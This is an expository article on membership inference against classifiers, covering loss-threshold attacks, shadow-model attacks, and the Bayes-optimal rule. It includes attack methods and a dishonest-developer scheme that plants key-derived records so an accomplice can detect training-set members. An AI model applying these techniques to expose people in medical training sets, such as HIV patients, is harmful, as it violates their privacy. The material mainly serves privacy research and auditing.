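# Loss-threshold membership inference against classifiers and its Bayes-optimal rule

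## Classifiers, loss and the question of membership

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. Records in the training set are members and all others are non-members. The model is called the target model, and whoever does the guessing is called the attacker, even if they are a developer checking their own model for leaks. One of the simplest attacks uses only the target model's loss on the record, which measures how badly the model predicts the record's correct label. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low loss is some evidence of membership. The loss-threshold attack, which dates from 2017, classifies a record as a member when its loss is below a chosen cut-off.

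The question of membership is older than its use on classifiers. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), it began in genomics, where Homer and colleagues asked whether published statistics about a pool of genomes could reveal that a particular person's DNA was in the pool.

Revealing that a record was in a training set is often harmless, as with a photograph of a truck used to train an image classifier, but it can also disclose a diagnosis. Suppose a clinic trains a classifier to choose a drug dose for people with HIV, using only the records of its own HIV patients. The records need not state the diagnosis, since every patient shares it. An insurer who already holds someone's record (age, weight, blood counts, other prescriptions) and works out that it was in the training set learns that the person has HIV. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks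 Against Machine Learning Models*, gave a dosage model as their example of how membership can reveal a disease. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, doubt that most published attacks threaten anyone in practice, but accept that membership is sensitive when all the training records come from patients with one condition, such as HIV or cancer.

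### From scores to loss

A classifier takes an input and computes one score, or logit, for each class it can choose between. The scores can be any real numbers. To turn them into probabilities, the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

p_j = exp(o_j) / Σ_k exp(o_k)

where o_j is the score of class j. An example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, has three classes (cat, chicken and dog) with scores 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

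The cross-entropy loss on a record with correct label y is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label:

loss = −ln p_y

If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. A model that gives the correct label probability 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, and one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct label approaches one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

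The loss therefore carries more information than a count of right and wrong answers. Two models may both label a picture correctly, one with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.99, but their losses are 0.51 and 0.01. Computing the loss also requires knowing the correct label.

### Why members tend to have lower loss

Training consists of many small adjustments to the model's parameters, each of which lowers the loss on a batch of training examples. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. For the chicken picture this is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the chicken score and lowers the other two. A step of size one applied directly to the scores would raise the chicken probability from 0.69 to 0.78 and cut the loss from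 0.37 to 0.25.

Real training changes the parameters rather than the scores directly, so a step taken on one picture also shifts the scores of every other input, including pictures outside the training set, which is how a classifier generalizes. But a new picture benefits only to the extent that it resembles the training pictures, while a training picture gets its own correction on every pass through the data. These corrections continue after the model labels the picture correctly, because the cross-entropy loss is still above zero.

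Linear regression allows an exact statement of the effect, with squared error as the loss. Fit the model once with record i in the data and once without it. The first model's prediction for the record turns out to be a weighted average of the record's own true value, with weight h, and the second model's prediction, with weight 1 − h. So the error shrinks in proportion:

error with the record = (1 − h) × error without it

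The weight h, called the record's leverage, lies between zero and one and depends on how unusual the record's features are. In a regression with 10 coefficients and 100 records, the average leverage is 0.1, and training on a record with that leverage cuts its error by 10% and its squared error by 19%. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, start from this identity and show that, with normally distributed data, the expected drop in loss is largest for records that are both unusual and hard to predict. For any one record, the drop is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the training set. Neural networks have no such exact formula, though the mechanism is similar.

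The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data from the same population. In terms of loss,

gap = average loss on new records − average loss on training records

A model's error on its training set is a biased estimate of its error on new data, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains, because the model depends on which records were in that set. Developers therefore measure the error on a test set that they keep out of training. A model is overfitted if there is a large gap between its training error and its test error. More flexible models and smaller training sets usually widen the gap. Techniques known as regularization narrow it but seldom close it. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image classifier on 25,000 pictures with several such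 techniques. Its accuracy was 92% on new pictures and still 8 percentage points higher on the training pictures.

All this concerns averages, but an attacker has to judge individual records. A blurred photograph from the training set may keep a loss of 1.5 throughout training, while a sharp, typical photograph from outside the set gets 0.01. The losses of members and non-members overlap, often heavily, and every version of the attack has to deal with this.

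### The membership game

To define the attacker's success precisely, researchers describe the attack as a game between the attacker and a challenger who trains the model. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) gives the following version.

1. The challenger draws a training set of n records at random from a population and trains the target model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin and keeps the result secret.
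3. On heads the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On tails the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
4. The attacker receives the record, access to the model, the number n and knowledge of the population, and guesses how the coin fell.

An attacker who ignores the model is right half the time. Anything better than that must come from the model.

That last claim depends on a detail in step 3. The fresh record comes from the whole population, so it may also be in the training set. Yeom and colleagues chose this deliberately. If the challenger had to pick a record outside the training set, common records would more often be members and rare ones non-members, and an attacker who knew the population could gain an advantage without consulting the model. Carlini and colleagues do exclude members from the fresh draw, which makes almost no difference in a large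 population. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) defines a game in which the population is a finite pool that includes the training set, and the attacker receives the entire pool.

Who picks the record matters more. In *SoK*, a survey of such games, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) point out that a game with a randomly drawn record measures the average person's risk. Outliers can face a much higher risk, and a game in which the attacker chooses the record measures that worst case.

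The game gives the attacker the full record, exactly as it would have entered the training set, together with its correct label. The attacker has to work out only whether the record was in the set, and the HIV example shows that this information can be valuable. A real attacker may never hold such a complete record, and Jebreel and colleagues count implausibly detailed knowledge among the reasons to discount an attack.

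The attacker can also query the model. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the outputs for chosen inputs, as a customer of an online prediction service does. With white-box access, the attacker can also inspect the parameters, for instance when the model runs on their own phone. Black-box access is enough to compute the cross-entropy loss if the service returns probabilities, but not if it returns only the predicted class, as some services do.

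Finally, the attacker may have other data from the same population, and perhaps knowledge of how the developer trained the target. The attacker can use these to train shadow models, which imitate the target. Because the attacker chooses each shadow model's training set, they know which records are members and can study how members and non-members differ. Shokri and colleagues, who introduced the technique, did not need to know the target's architecture when they could train the shadow models on the same commercial platform. The plain loss-threshold attack can work without shadow models, since it needs only one query per record and a threshold.

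Differential privacy approaches the same question from the side of the defender. It is a guarantee about the training procedure, and it limits how much one record can change the distribution of trained models. Formally, a training algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and for any set Y of possible models,

Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y]

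With ε = 0.1, replacing one person's record with another's can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. Smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy and limit the success of every membership attack. Developers usually achieve them by adding random noise during training.

Neither the guarantee nor the game covers facts that hold for a whole population. If a model reveals that a visible trait is correlated with a genetic disease, it exposes everyone with the trait, including people whose data the developer never had. Shokri and colleagues set this kind of inference aside because no useful model could prevent it. Membership inference concerns only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about anyone else.

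### Measuring an attack

Take 100 members and 100 non-members, compute the target model's loss on each, and try three thresholds. The counts here are invented for illustration.

| Threshold on the loss | Members below it | Non-members below it | TPR | FPR | Membership advantage | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 20% | 0.20 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 50 | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 65% | 62% |
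| 2 | 95 | 75 | 95% | 75% | 0.20 | 60% | 56% |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack labels 80 of the 100 members as members, but also 50 of the 100 non-members.

Membership advantage is TPR minus FPR, here 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of zero and a perfect attacker has an advantage of one. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when members and non-members are equally common. Half the records are then members, of which the attack gets a share TPR right, and half are non-members, of which it gets 1 − FPR right, so

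balanced accuracy = ½ × TPR + ½ × (1 − FPR) = ½ + ½ × advantage

The two measures carry the same information on different scales: an advantage of 0.30 is a balanced accuracy of 65%.

Raising the threshold makes the attack flag more examples as members. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as the probability that a randomly chosen member has a lower loss than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the three points in the table and the corners where the attack flags nobody or everybody with straight lines gives an area of about 0.68 under the curve.

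Averages like these can hide large differences between thresholds. The thresholds 0.05 and 2 have the same advantage and balanced accuracy, though the first flags 60 records and the second 170. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%. The table is too small for that, since with 100 non-members the lowest FPR above zero is 1%.

Precision is the share of records called members that really are members. At the threshold of 0.5 the attack flags 130 records and is right about 80, a precision of 62%. Unlike the TPR and the FPR, precision depends on the prior, λ, which is the probability that a record is a member before anyone consults the model. The fair coin in the membership game sets λ at one half. In general, Bayes' rule gives

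precision = λ × TPR / (λ × TPR + (1 − λ) × FPR)

and if only one record in ten were a member, the same attack at the same threshold would have a precision of 15%.

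## 2017 to 2018: from shadow models to one threshold on the loss

In the attack that Shokri and colleagues presented in 2017, the attacker trains a second classifier, the attack model, to distinguish members from non-members by the target model's outputs. The attacker therefore doesn't have to decide beforehand how those outputs differ. A year later, Yeom and colleagues came close to this attack's precision on some of the same benchmarks by querying the target once for each example and comparing the example's loss with a single threshold.

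### Shadow models and the attack model

The 2017 attack has five steps.

1. The attacker gathers data that resembles the target's training data. For each shadow model, they draw a training set from it and an equally large test set with no records in common.
2. The attacker trains one shadow model on each training set.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model on both of its sets and keeps the full list of class probabilities for every record. Each list gets the label "in" if the record was in that model's training set and "out" if it was not.
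4. The attacker sorts the labelled lists by the record's true class and trains one attack model per class.
5. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and passes the resulting probabilities to the attack model for the record's class.

Shokri and colleagues trained from 10 shadow models for hospital records to 100 for photographs. Their usual attack model was a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units.

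Step 1 looks like the hardest for a real attacker, so they also tried it with poorer data. The target was a model on Google's platform that sorted shoppers into 100 styles from 600 yes-or-no facts about what they had bought. With real shopping records for the shadow models, the attack had a precision of 0.935, measured on equal numbers of members and non-members. Precision fell to 0.795 when the attacker knew only how often people bought each product and made up records from those frequencies. An attacker with no data could search for made-up inputs that the target classified confidently, which took an average of 156 queries per record. That version had a precision of 0.896 but found only about half of the members.

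The results also varied widely between tasks. When the target classifier sorted the same shopping records into 2 styles instead of 100, the attack's precision was 0.505, barely better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suspected overfitting, among other causes. But the attack model was also a trained classifier, and its success did not show which feature of the outputs it used.

### The bounded-loss attack

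Yeom and colleagues started with a rule simple enough to analyse. For a loss that always lies between 0 and some maximum B, the attacker computes the target's loss ℓ on the record, answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B, and otherwise answers "member". The probability of answering "member" therefore falls from 1 at zero loss to 0 at the maximum loss.

The advantage of this attack follows directly from the definitions. Write E for the average over everything random in the membership game, including the draw of the training set, and let "non-member" stand for the fresh record that the challenger draws on tails. Then

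TPR = E[1 − ℓ/B | member] = 1 − E[ℓ | member] / B

FPR = E[1 − ℓ/B | non-member] = 1 − E[ℓ | non-member] / B

and subtracting the second from the first gives

advantage = (E[ℓ | non-member] − E[ℓ | member]) / B = gap / B

The advantage equals the generalization gap divided by the maximum loss. If losses run from 0 to 4 and average 0.2 on members and 1.0 on new records, the advantage is 0.8/4, or 0.20. The gap here is an average over all the training sets the developer might have drawn, so one model's gap can differ from it.

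Answering at random may seem a strange way to attack, but it amounts to using a random threshold. Suppose the attacker picks a threshold uniformly between 0 and B and calls the record a member unless its loss exceeds the threshold. The threshold falls below ℓ with probability ℓ/B, so this procedure gives each answer exactly as often as the original one. It follows that gap/B is the average advantage over all thresholds from 0 to B, and that at least one fixed threshold does as well or better. A positive gap therefore guarantees that some loss-threshold attack works, though not that the attacker can find the threshold. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2023) cites further work that bounds attack success from below by the gap, again under assumptions about the loss. (Yeom and colleagues also prove an upper bound for differentially private training.)

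Cross-entropy has no maximum, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. A service that never reports a probability below 0.001 would limit the loss to 6.9, but the guarantee weakens as the bound B grows.

The theorem is most useful with the 0-1 loss, which is 0 when the model predicts the correct label and 1 when it does not. Here B is 1 and nothing random remains in the attack: a correctly classified record is a member, and a misclassified one is a non-member. The TPR is the model's accuracy on its training data, the FPR is its accuracy on new data, and the advantage is the difference. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) names this rule the gap attack and gives its success as

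balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × (training accuracy − test accuracy)

The gap attack, which needs only the predicted label, has an advantage of 0.08 and a balanced accuracy of 54% against a model that correctly classifies all of its training pictures and 92% of new ones.

This rule may also explain one of the 2017 results. Shokri and colleagues tested a possible defence in which a shopping model output only the predicted label. Their attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%, with a precision of 0.60 and a recall (another name for the TPR) of 0.99. They attributed the remaining success to the target misclassifying members and non-members into different classes. But the target's accuracy on new records was 66%. If it classified 99% of its training records correctly, the gap attack would have a TPR of 0.99, an FPR of 0.66 and a precision of 0.99/1.65, or 0.60. The trained attack model apparently did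 no better with the labels than the gap attack would. The match is looser for the hospital records.

*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) compared the gap attack with more elaborate ones. The gap attack achieved 92.8% of the best attack's advantage on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 74.9% on Texas hospital records. The best results came from an attack that used only the predicted probability of the correct label. The cross-entropy loss is a function of that probability, so a threshold on either gives the same attack.

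### The Gaussian-error attack

The bounded-loss attack exploits only a difference in averages. An attacker who knows the whole distribution of errors for members and for non-members can do better, by working out which of the two makes the observed error more likely. Yeom and colleagues carried this out for regression, where the model predicts a number and the error ε is the true value minus the prediction. They assumed that errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero in both groups, with standard deviation σ_S for members and a larger one, σ_D, for non-members. The two densities are

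f_member(ε) = exp(−ε² / 2σ_S²) / (σ_S √(2π))

f_non-member(ε) = exp(−ε² / 2σ_D²) / (σ_D √(2π))

The members' curve is taller and narrower, so it is the higher of the two near zero and the lower one far from zero. The attacker answers "member" wherever it is higher, which is the best possible rule when the challenger's coin is fair. The curves cross where the densities are equal. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

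ln(σ_D / σ_S) = (ε² / 2) × (1/σ_S² − 1/σ_D²)

Let r = σ_D / σ_S, which serves as the measure of overfitting. Solving for ε puts the crossing points at plus and minus

ε* = σ_S × r × √(2 ln r / (r² − 1))

The TPR is the probability that a member's error lies within ε* of zero, and the FPR is the same probability for a non-member. A normal variable falls within x standard deviations of its mean with probability erf(x/√2), where erf is the error function, so

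advantage = erf(r √(ln r / (r² − 1))) − erf(√(ln r / (r² − 1)))

If a model's errors are twice as large on new data as on its training data, then r = 2 and the curves cross at σ_D√(2 × 0.693 / 3), which is about 0.68σ_D, or 1.36σ_S. About 83% of members and 50% of non-members have errors smaller than this in magnitude, and the advantage is about 0.32.

In regression the loss is the squared error, so checking whether ε lies within ε* of zero amounts to applying a threshold to the loss. For r = 2, the threshold is about 1.85 (1.36²) times the average training loss.

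Developers often publish only one standard error, so the attacker may know σ_S but not σ_D. Yeom and colleagues suggest assuming that the two are almost equal. As r approaches 1, ε* approaches σ_S, and the attacker classifies a record as a member if its loss is below the average training loss. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows that this simpler rule performs almost as well as the optimal one unless the model overfits badly.

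| Error ratio r | Crossing point ε* | TPR | FPR | Advantage | Advantage with the threshold at σ_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05σ_S | 71% | 66% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.36σ_S | 83% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.83σ_S | 93% | 29% | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Yeom and colleagues tested both versions on linear regressions and decision trees, using data on gene expression in rats' eyes, doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and film ratings. When the attacker knew both standard deviations, the results agreed with the formula. When the attacker knew only σ_S, the attack did much better than predicted, and sometimes better than when the attacker knew both. This happened because many more training errors were close to zero than in a normal distribution, so a tighter threshold excluded non-members and lost few members. *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues,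 2020), the journal version of the paper, plots the errors of one overfitted decision tree. The graph would have to be almost ten times as tall to fit the bar at zero.

### One query against an image classifier

For neural networks, Yeom and colleagues still used the average training loss as the threshold. Neither derivation covers this case, because cross-entropy has no maximum and does not come from normally distributed errors. But the rule is easy to apply, since researchers often report a new network's average training loss.

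The test used 17,500 handwritten digits from MNIST and 15,000 photographs each from CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and CIFAR-100. Half of each set served as training data and the other half as non-members. Yeom and colleagues compared their precision with Shokri and colleagues' figures. Recall was above 0.99 throughout. The last two columns show the false-positive rates calculated from precision.

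| Dataset | Precision, average-loss threshold | Precision, shadow models | FPR, average-loss threshold | FPR, shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.517 | 98% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72–0.74 | 44% | 35–39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | above 0.99 | 14% | about 1% or less |

When members and non-members are equally common, FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / precision. On CIFAR-10, the attack had a TPR of almost 1 and a precision of 0.694, so it misclassified about 0.306/0.694, or 44%, of non-members as members. Later tests at low false-positive rates exposed this weakness.

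Yeom and colleagues describe their attack's precision as only slightly lower than that of the shadow models. This is fair for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100, where the single threshold produced at least fourteen times as many false positives. On MNIST, both attacks were close to useless.

The threshold was evidently too loose, since more than 99% of members had a loss below the members' own average. An average can be that high only if a few very large losses raise it, or if the recorded figure includes losses from earlier in training, when they were higher.

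The comparison in the table is also rough, because the two groups attacked different models. The shadow-model figure for MNIST comes from a classifier trained by Google's platform, and the CIFAR-10 range consists of medians over the ten classes, for networks trained on 5,000 and 10,000 images. Yeom and colleagues attacked their own networks, trained on 7,500 images. Their results can't rank the two attacks precisely, but they are good evidence that most of what the shadow-model attack detected on CIFAR-10 was a difference in loss. The loss-threshold attack also replaced training 100 networks with one query per picture.

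### Overfitting is sufficient but not necessary

If a bounded loss is higher on average for new records than for members, some threshold on it has a positive advantage, so overfitting is enough for an attack to succeed. Overfitting isn't necessary, though, because two groups can have the same average loss and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose every member has a loss of 0.5, while new records have losses of 0.1 and 0.9 equally often. Both averages are 0.5, but an attacker who guesses "member" exactly when the loss is 0.5 is always right.

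Yeom and colleagues prove a much stronger result for a dishonest developer, who can bring the membership advantage close to its maximum while barely changing the generalization gap. Before training, the developer adds a few meaningless records for each real one, using a secret key and the real record to determine their inputs and labels. An accomplice who holds the key can compute the same inputs and labels for any record, query the model on those inputs, and check whether it returns those labels. With three added records and ten classes, a non-member passes by chance about one time in a thousand. The generalization gap barely changes because ordinary inputs almost never coincide with the meaningless ones. In experiments on sufficiently large image networks, the advantage was at least 0.9 and the models lost between 1.4 and 4.7 percentage points of accuracy. For the MNIST networks, the advantage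 was close to its maximum with an accuracy gap below 2 points.

The construction settles the logical question but reveals little about honestly trained models. Adversarial training is an honest practice that adds to leakage. It teaches a classifier to keep its answer when someone alters the input slightly. In the 2020 version of the paper, Yeom and colleagues show that this stability can be greater around training pictures than around new ones. They guessed membership correctly up to 90% of the time on a set of face photographs by measuring how much a picture had to change before the classifier's label changed. This is still overfitting in a way, but the usual gap between training and test accuracy does not measure it.

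For ordinary training, the gap is a useful but imprecise guide to attack success. Shokri and colleagues had already noticed this with their shopping data. A model from Amazon's platform had an accuracy gap of 50 percentage points and a median attack precision of 0.84, while a model from Google's had a smaller gap, 34 points, but a higher precision, 0.94. In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) used a stronger attack from 2021 on more than 1,000 image classifiers with the same architecture and similar training sets. Success clearly rose with the gap, but it varied up to tenfold among models with the same gap. In one of their smaller experiments, a network trained on unaltered pictures had a gap of 23 points, and the attack found 19.6% of its members at an FPR of 0.1%. Adding mirror images to the training data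 widened the gap to 26 points but cut that share to 4.5%.

Label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model on slightly softened labels instead of fully certain ones, can make membership inference easier. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) tested attacks based on the loss and on the entropy of the output against a CIFAR-10 network. They report an advantage of 22% where the accuracy gap was 12 points, so using the probabilities gave nearly twice the advantage of the gap attack. With label smoothing, the gap grew by less than 2 points, but the advantage rose to 37%. They suggest that smoothing leaves a recognizable pattern in the predictions on training records.

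A few records can also be badly exposed even when the average gap is small. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) attacked only records with few close neighbours in the data in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*. They compared the target's loss on each record with the losses of models trained without it. They selected 16 of 20,000 MNIST digits and tested each on 50 models trained with it and 50 trained without it. The attack recognized 591 of the 800 cases of membership and raised 42 false alarms, even though the models generalized well. Results on other data were much weaker. For five patients in a cancer dataset, the attack recognized 8 of 250 cases of membership and raised one false alarm.

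Khalil and colleagues found the same kind of record in their best-generalizing CIFAR-10 network. At an FPR of 1%, the members that the loss exposed most reliably were mostly atypical of their classes, such as a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a large blue sky.

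## 2019: deriving the Bayes-optimal rule

Yeom and colleagues could give the best threshold only for regression models with normally distributed errors. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) derived the best possible rule without assuming any particular distribution of losses. They assumed instead that training draws the parameters at random, with a higher probability for those with a lower total loss on the training set. Under this assumption, the best rule still compares a record's loss with a threshold, but the threshold differs between records.

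The rule is Bayes-optimal. It starts from the exact probability of membership given everything the attacker knows, so no other rule can make fewer errors on average.

### A model of training

Each record z_i in a pool of n records has a membership variable m_i, which is 1 if the record is in the training set and 0 if it is not. The membership variables are independent, and each is 1 with probability λ, so the size of the training set is random. If the developer always picked exactly half of the pool, the variables would not be independent, because anyone who knew all but one of them could work out the last by counting.

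Training then draws the parameters θ from the distribution

p(θ | records, memberships) ∝ exp(−(1/T) × Σ m_i ℓ(θ, z_i))

where ℓ(θ, z_i) is the loss on record z_i of the model with parameters θ. Non-members have m_i = 0 and drop out, so the sum is the total loss on the training set. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing the right-hand side by its integral over all possible parameters gives a probability density. Physicists know this form as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, with energy in place of loss, and T is accordingly the temperature.

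The temperature T sets how strongly training favours a low loss. Suppose one choice of parameters has a total training loss of 10 and another has 12. At T = 1, the first is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the second. This ratio falls to about 1.2 at T = 10 and rises to almost 500 million at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, training always returns the parameters with the lowest loss.

When the loss is cross-entropy, T = 1 weights the parameters as a Bayesian would after seeing the data, if they had considered all parameters equally plausible beforehand. This is because the exponential of minus the loss is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so the exponential of minus the total loss is the probability it gives to all the training labels together.

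Some training procedures are designed to sample from this distribution. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, for example, adds random noise to each training step so that the parameters keep moving through the distribution instead of settling at a minimum. *Privacy for Free* (2015) shows that one draw from the Bayesian distribution is a case of the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy. *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis* (2016) uses the mechanism's parameter ε to trade privacy against fidelity to the data. The temperature is inversely proportional to ε, with T = 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the largest change that one record can make to the total loss.

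Most developers train with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which takes steps on random batches of data and adds no such noise. Sablayrolles and colleagues argue that the random batches supply enough randomness, and they associate a small T with a version of the method that averages the parameters over many steps. The distribution is therefore a modelling assumption for ordinary training.

### Theorem 1: Bayes' formula

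The attacker has a record z and, for now, the complete parameters θ. We start with white-box access so that we can see later whether the attacker needs it. The attacker wants to know P(m = 1 | θ, z), where m is the membership variable of z. R denotes the other n − 1 records in the pool and their memberships.

The attacker doesn't know R. But they can work out the answer for each possible R and average the answers:

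P(m = 1 | θ, z) = E_R[ P(m = 1 | θ, z, R) ]

This is the law of total expectation. It requires no assumption about training, but the average must weight each R by its probability given θ and z.

Now hold R fixed and write

a = λ × p(θ | m = 1, z, R)

b = (1 − λ) × p(θ | m = 0, z, R)

Here a measures how likely it is that z is a member and training produces θ, and b measures how likely it is that z is not a member and training produces θ. Bayes' formula gives the membership probability as a/(a + b). This step uses the independence of the coin flips. Without it, R alone could provide information about m, and λ would no longer be the right prior.

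Dividing top and bottom by a turns the fraction into 1/(1 + b/a). This equals σ(ln(a/b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the sigmoid function, which converts the logarithm of the odds into a probability. The logarithm of a/b splits into a part from the model and a part from the prior, and the result is Theorem 1:

P(m = 1 | θ, z) = E_R[ σ( ln( p(θ | m = 1, z, R) / p(θ | m = 0, z, R) ) + ln(λ/(1 − λ)) ) ]

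The loss does not appear in it. Theorem 1 holds for any training procedure with some randomness in it, whatever the distribution. (Without randomness, an attacker who knew R could retrain with and without z and see which run reproduced θ.)

### Theorem 2: singling out one record

The exponential distribution enters only now. Let L(θ) be the total loss on the members in R. If z is not a member, training draws θ from

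q(θ) = exp(−L(θ)/T) / ∫ exp(−L(t)/T) dt

where t runs over all possible parameters. So q is the distribution of models trained on the other members and not on z. These are the OUT models for z.

If z is a member, the total loss has one more term, ℓ(θ, z). The exponential of a sum is a product, so the extra term becomes a separate factor above and below the line. Dividing both by ∫ exp(−L(t)/T) dt gives

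p(θ | m = 1, z, R) = exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T) × q(θ) / ∫ exp(−ℓ(t, z)/T) q(t) dt

Adding z to the training set therefore reweights the OUT models according to their loss on z, and the integral in the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one again.

The ratio that Theorem 1 needs is this density divided by q(θ). The factor q(θ) cancels and leaves

p(θ | m = 1, z, R) / p(θ | m = 0, z, R) = exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T) / ∫ exp(−ℓ(t, z)/T) q(t) dt

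The integral is the average of exp(−loss/T) over the OUT models. To put it on the same scale as a loss, define

τ(z) = −T × ln( average over OUT models of exp(−loss on z / T) )

The ratio is then exp((τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z))/T). Its logarithm is the score

s = (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T

and substituting it into Theorem 1 gives Theorem 2:

P(m = 1 | θ, z) = E_R[ σ( s + ln(λ/(1 − λ)) ) ]

If the target model's loss on z equals τ(z), the score is zero and the membership probability stays at its prior value, λ. A lower loss raises the probability, and a higher loss reduces it.

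The derivation also holds when the developer adds a penalty on large parameters to the total loss. The penalty is the same whether or not z is a member, so it becomes part of q and cancels out along with q.

### τ as a soft minimum

Suppose T = 1 and four OUT models have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 and 2.0 on z. The true average covers every model that training could produce without z, so these four only estimate it. The exponentials of minus the losses are 0.819, 0.607, 0.333 and 0.135. Their average is 0.473, and

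τ = −ln 0.473 ≈ 0.75

The four losses average 0.95, and the smallest is 0.2. τ always lies between the average and the minimum because the exponential gives low losses more weight. Here the model with a loss of 0.2 contributes 43% of the sum of exponentials, and the one with a loss of 2.0 contributes only 7%. If the largest loss rose from 2.0 to 10, the average would rise to 2.95, but τ would rise only to 0.82. Sablayrolles and colleagues call τ a soft minimum for this reason and interpret it as the typical loss on z of models not trained on it.

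The extra weight on low losses is justified because a model can have a low loss on z without having trained on it. If a fair share of OUT models have a low loss on z, a low loss in the target model is weak evidence of membership, even if the remaining OUT models have high losses.

If the target's loss on z is 0.05, the score is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. With λ = 0.5, the prior term is zero and the membership probability is σ(0.70), or about 0.67. With λ = 0.1, the prior term is ln(1/9) = −2.20 and the probability is σ(−1.50), or about 0.18.

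The target assigns the correct label a probability of 0.951, about twice the OUT models' average of 0.473. Observing the target therefore roughly doubles the odds of membership, from 1:1 to 2:1 in the first case and from 1:9 to 2:9 in the second. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* uses this ratio, the target's confidence divided by the average confidence of other models, as an equivalent form of its score.

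Temperature changes both the threshold and the strength of the evidence. The table shows the membership probability for three possible losses of the target, with the same four OUT losses and λ = 0.5.

| T | τ | Target loss 0.05 | Target loss 0.5 | Target loss 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.16 | about 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

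At high temperatures, τ approaches the ordinary average of the losses, and every membership probability approaches the prior. At low temperatures, τ approaches the smallest loss, and a small difference between an example's loss and τ is enough to push the probability close to 0 or 1. A loss of 0.5 is mild evidence of membership at T = 1 and fairly strong evidence against it at T = 0.1.

A higher temperature weakens the evidence both for and against membership by moving the score towards zero. When the target's loss is high, as in the right-hand column, the score is negative and a higher temperature raises it. Sablayrolles and colleagues' remark that a higher temperature lowers the score and so protects the training data is therefore not true in general. The table is a simplification because it keeps the OUT losses fixed, whereas a real change of temperature would alter them too.

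### From a probability to a decision

Suppose that the attacker knows R, so that there is nothing to average over, and that both kinds of error are equally costly. The best answer is then "member" whenever the membership probability exceeds one half. The sigmoid exceeds one half exactly when its argument is positive:

(τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z))/T + ln(λ/(1 − λ)) > 0

Solving for the loss gives the loss-threshold attack with a per-example threshold. The attacker answers "member" if

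ℓ(θ, z) < τ(z) + T × ln(λ/(1 − λ))

For λ = 0.5 the threshold is τ, which is 0.75 in the worked example, so a target loss of 0.05 gives the answer "member". For λ = 0.1 the threshold is 0.75 − 2.20 = −1.45. Cross-entropy loss is never negative, so the best answer is "non-member" whatever the target's loss. Even a loss of zero would only about double the attacker's prior odds of membership, which are 1:9.

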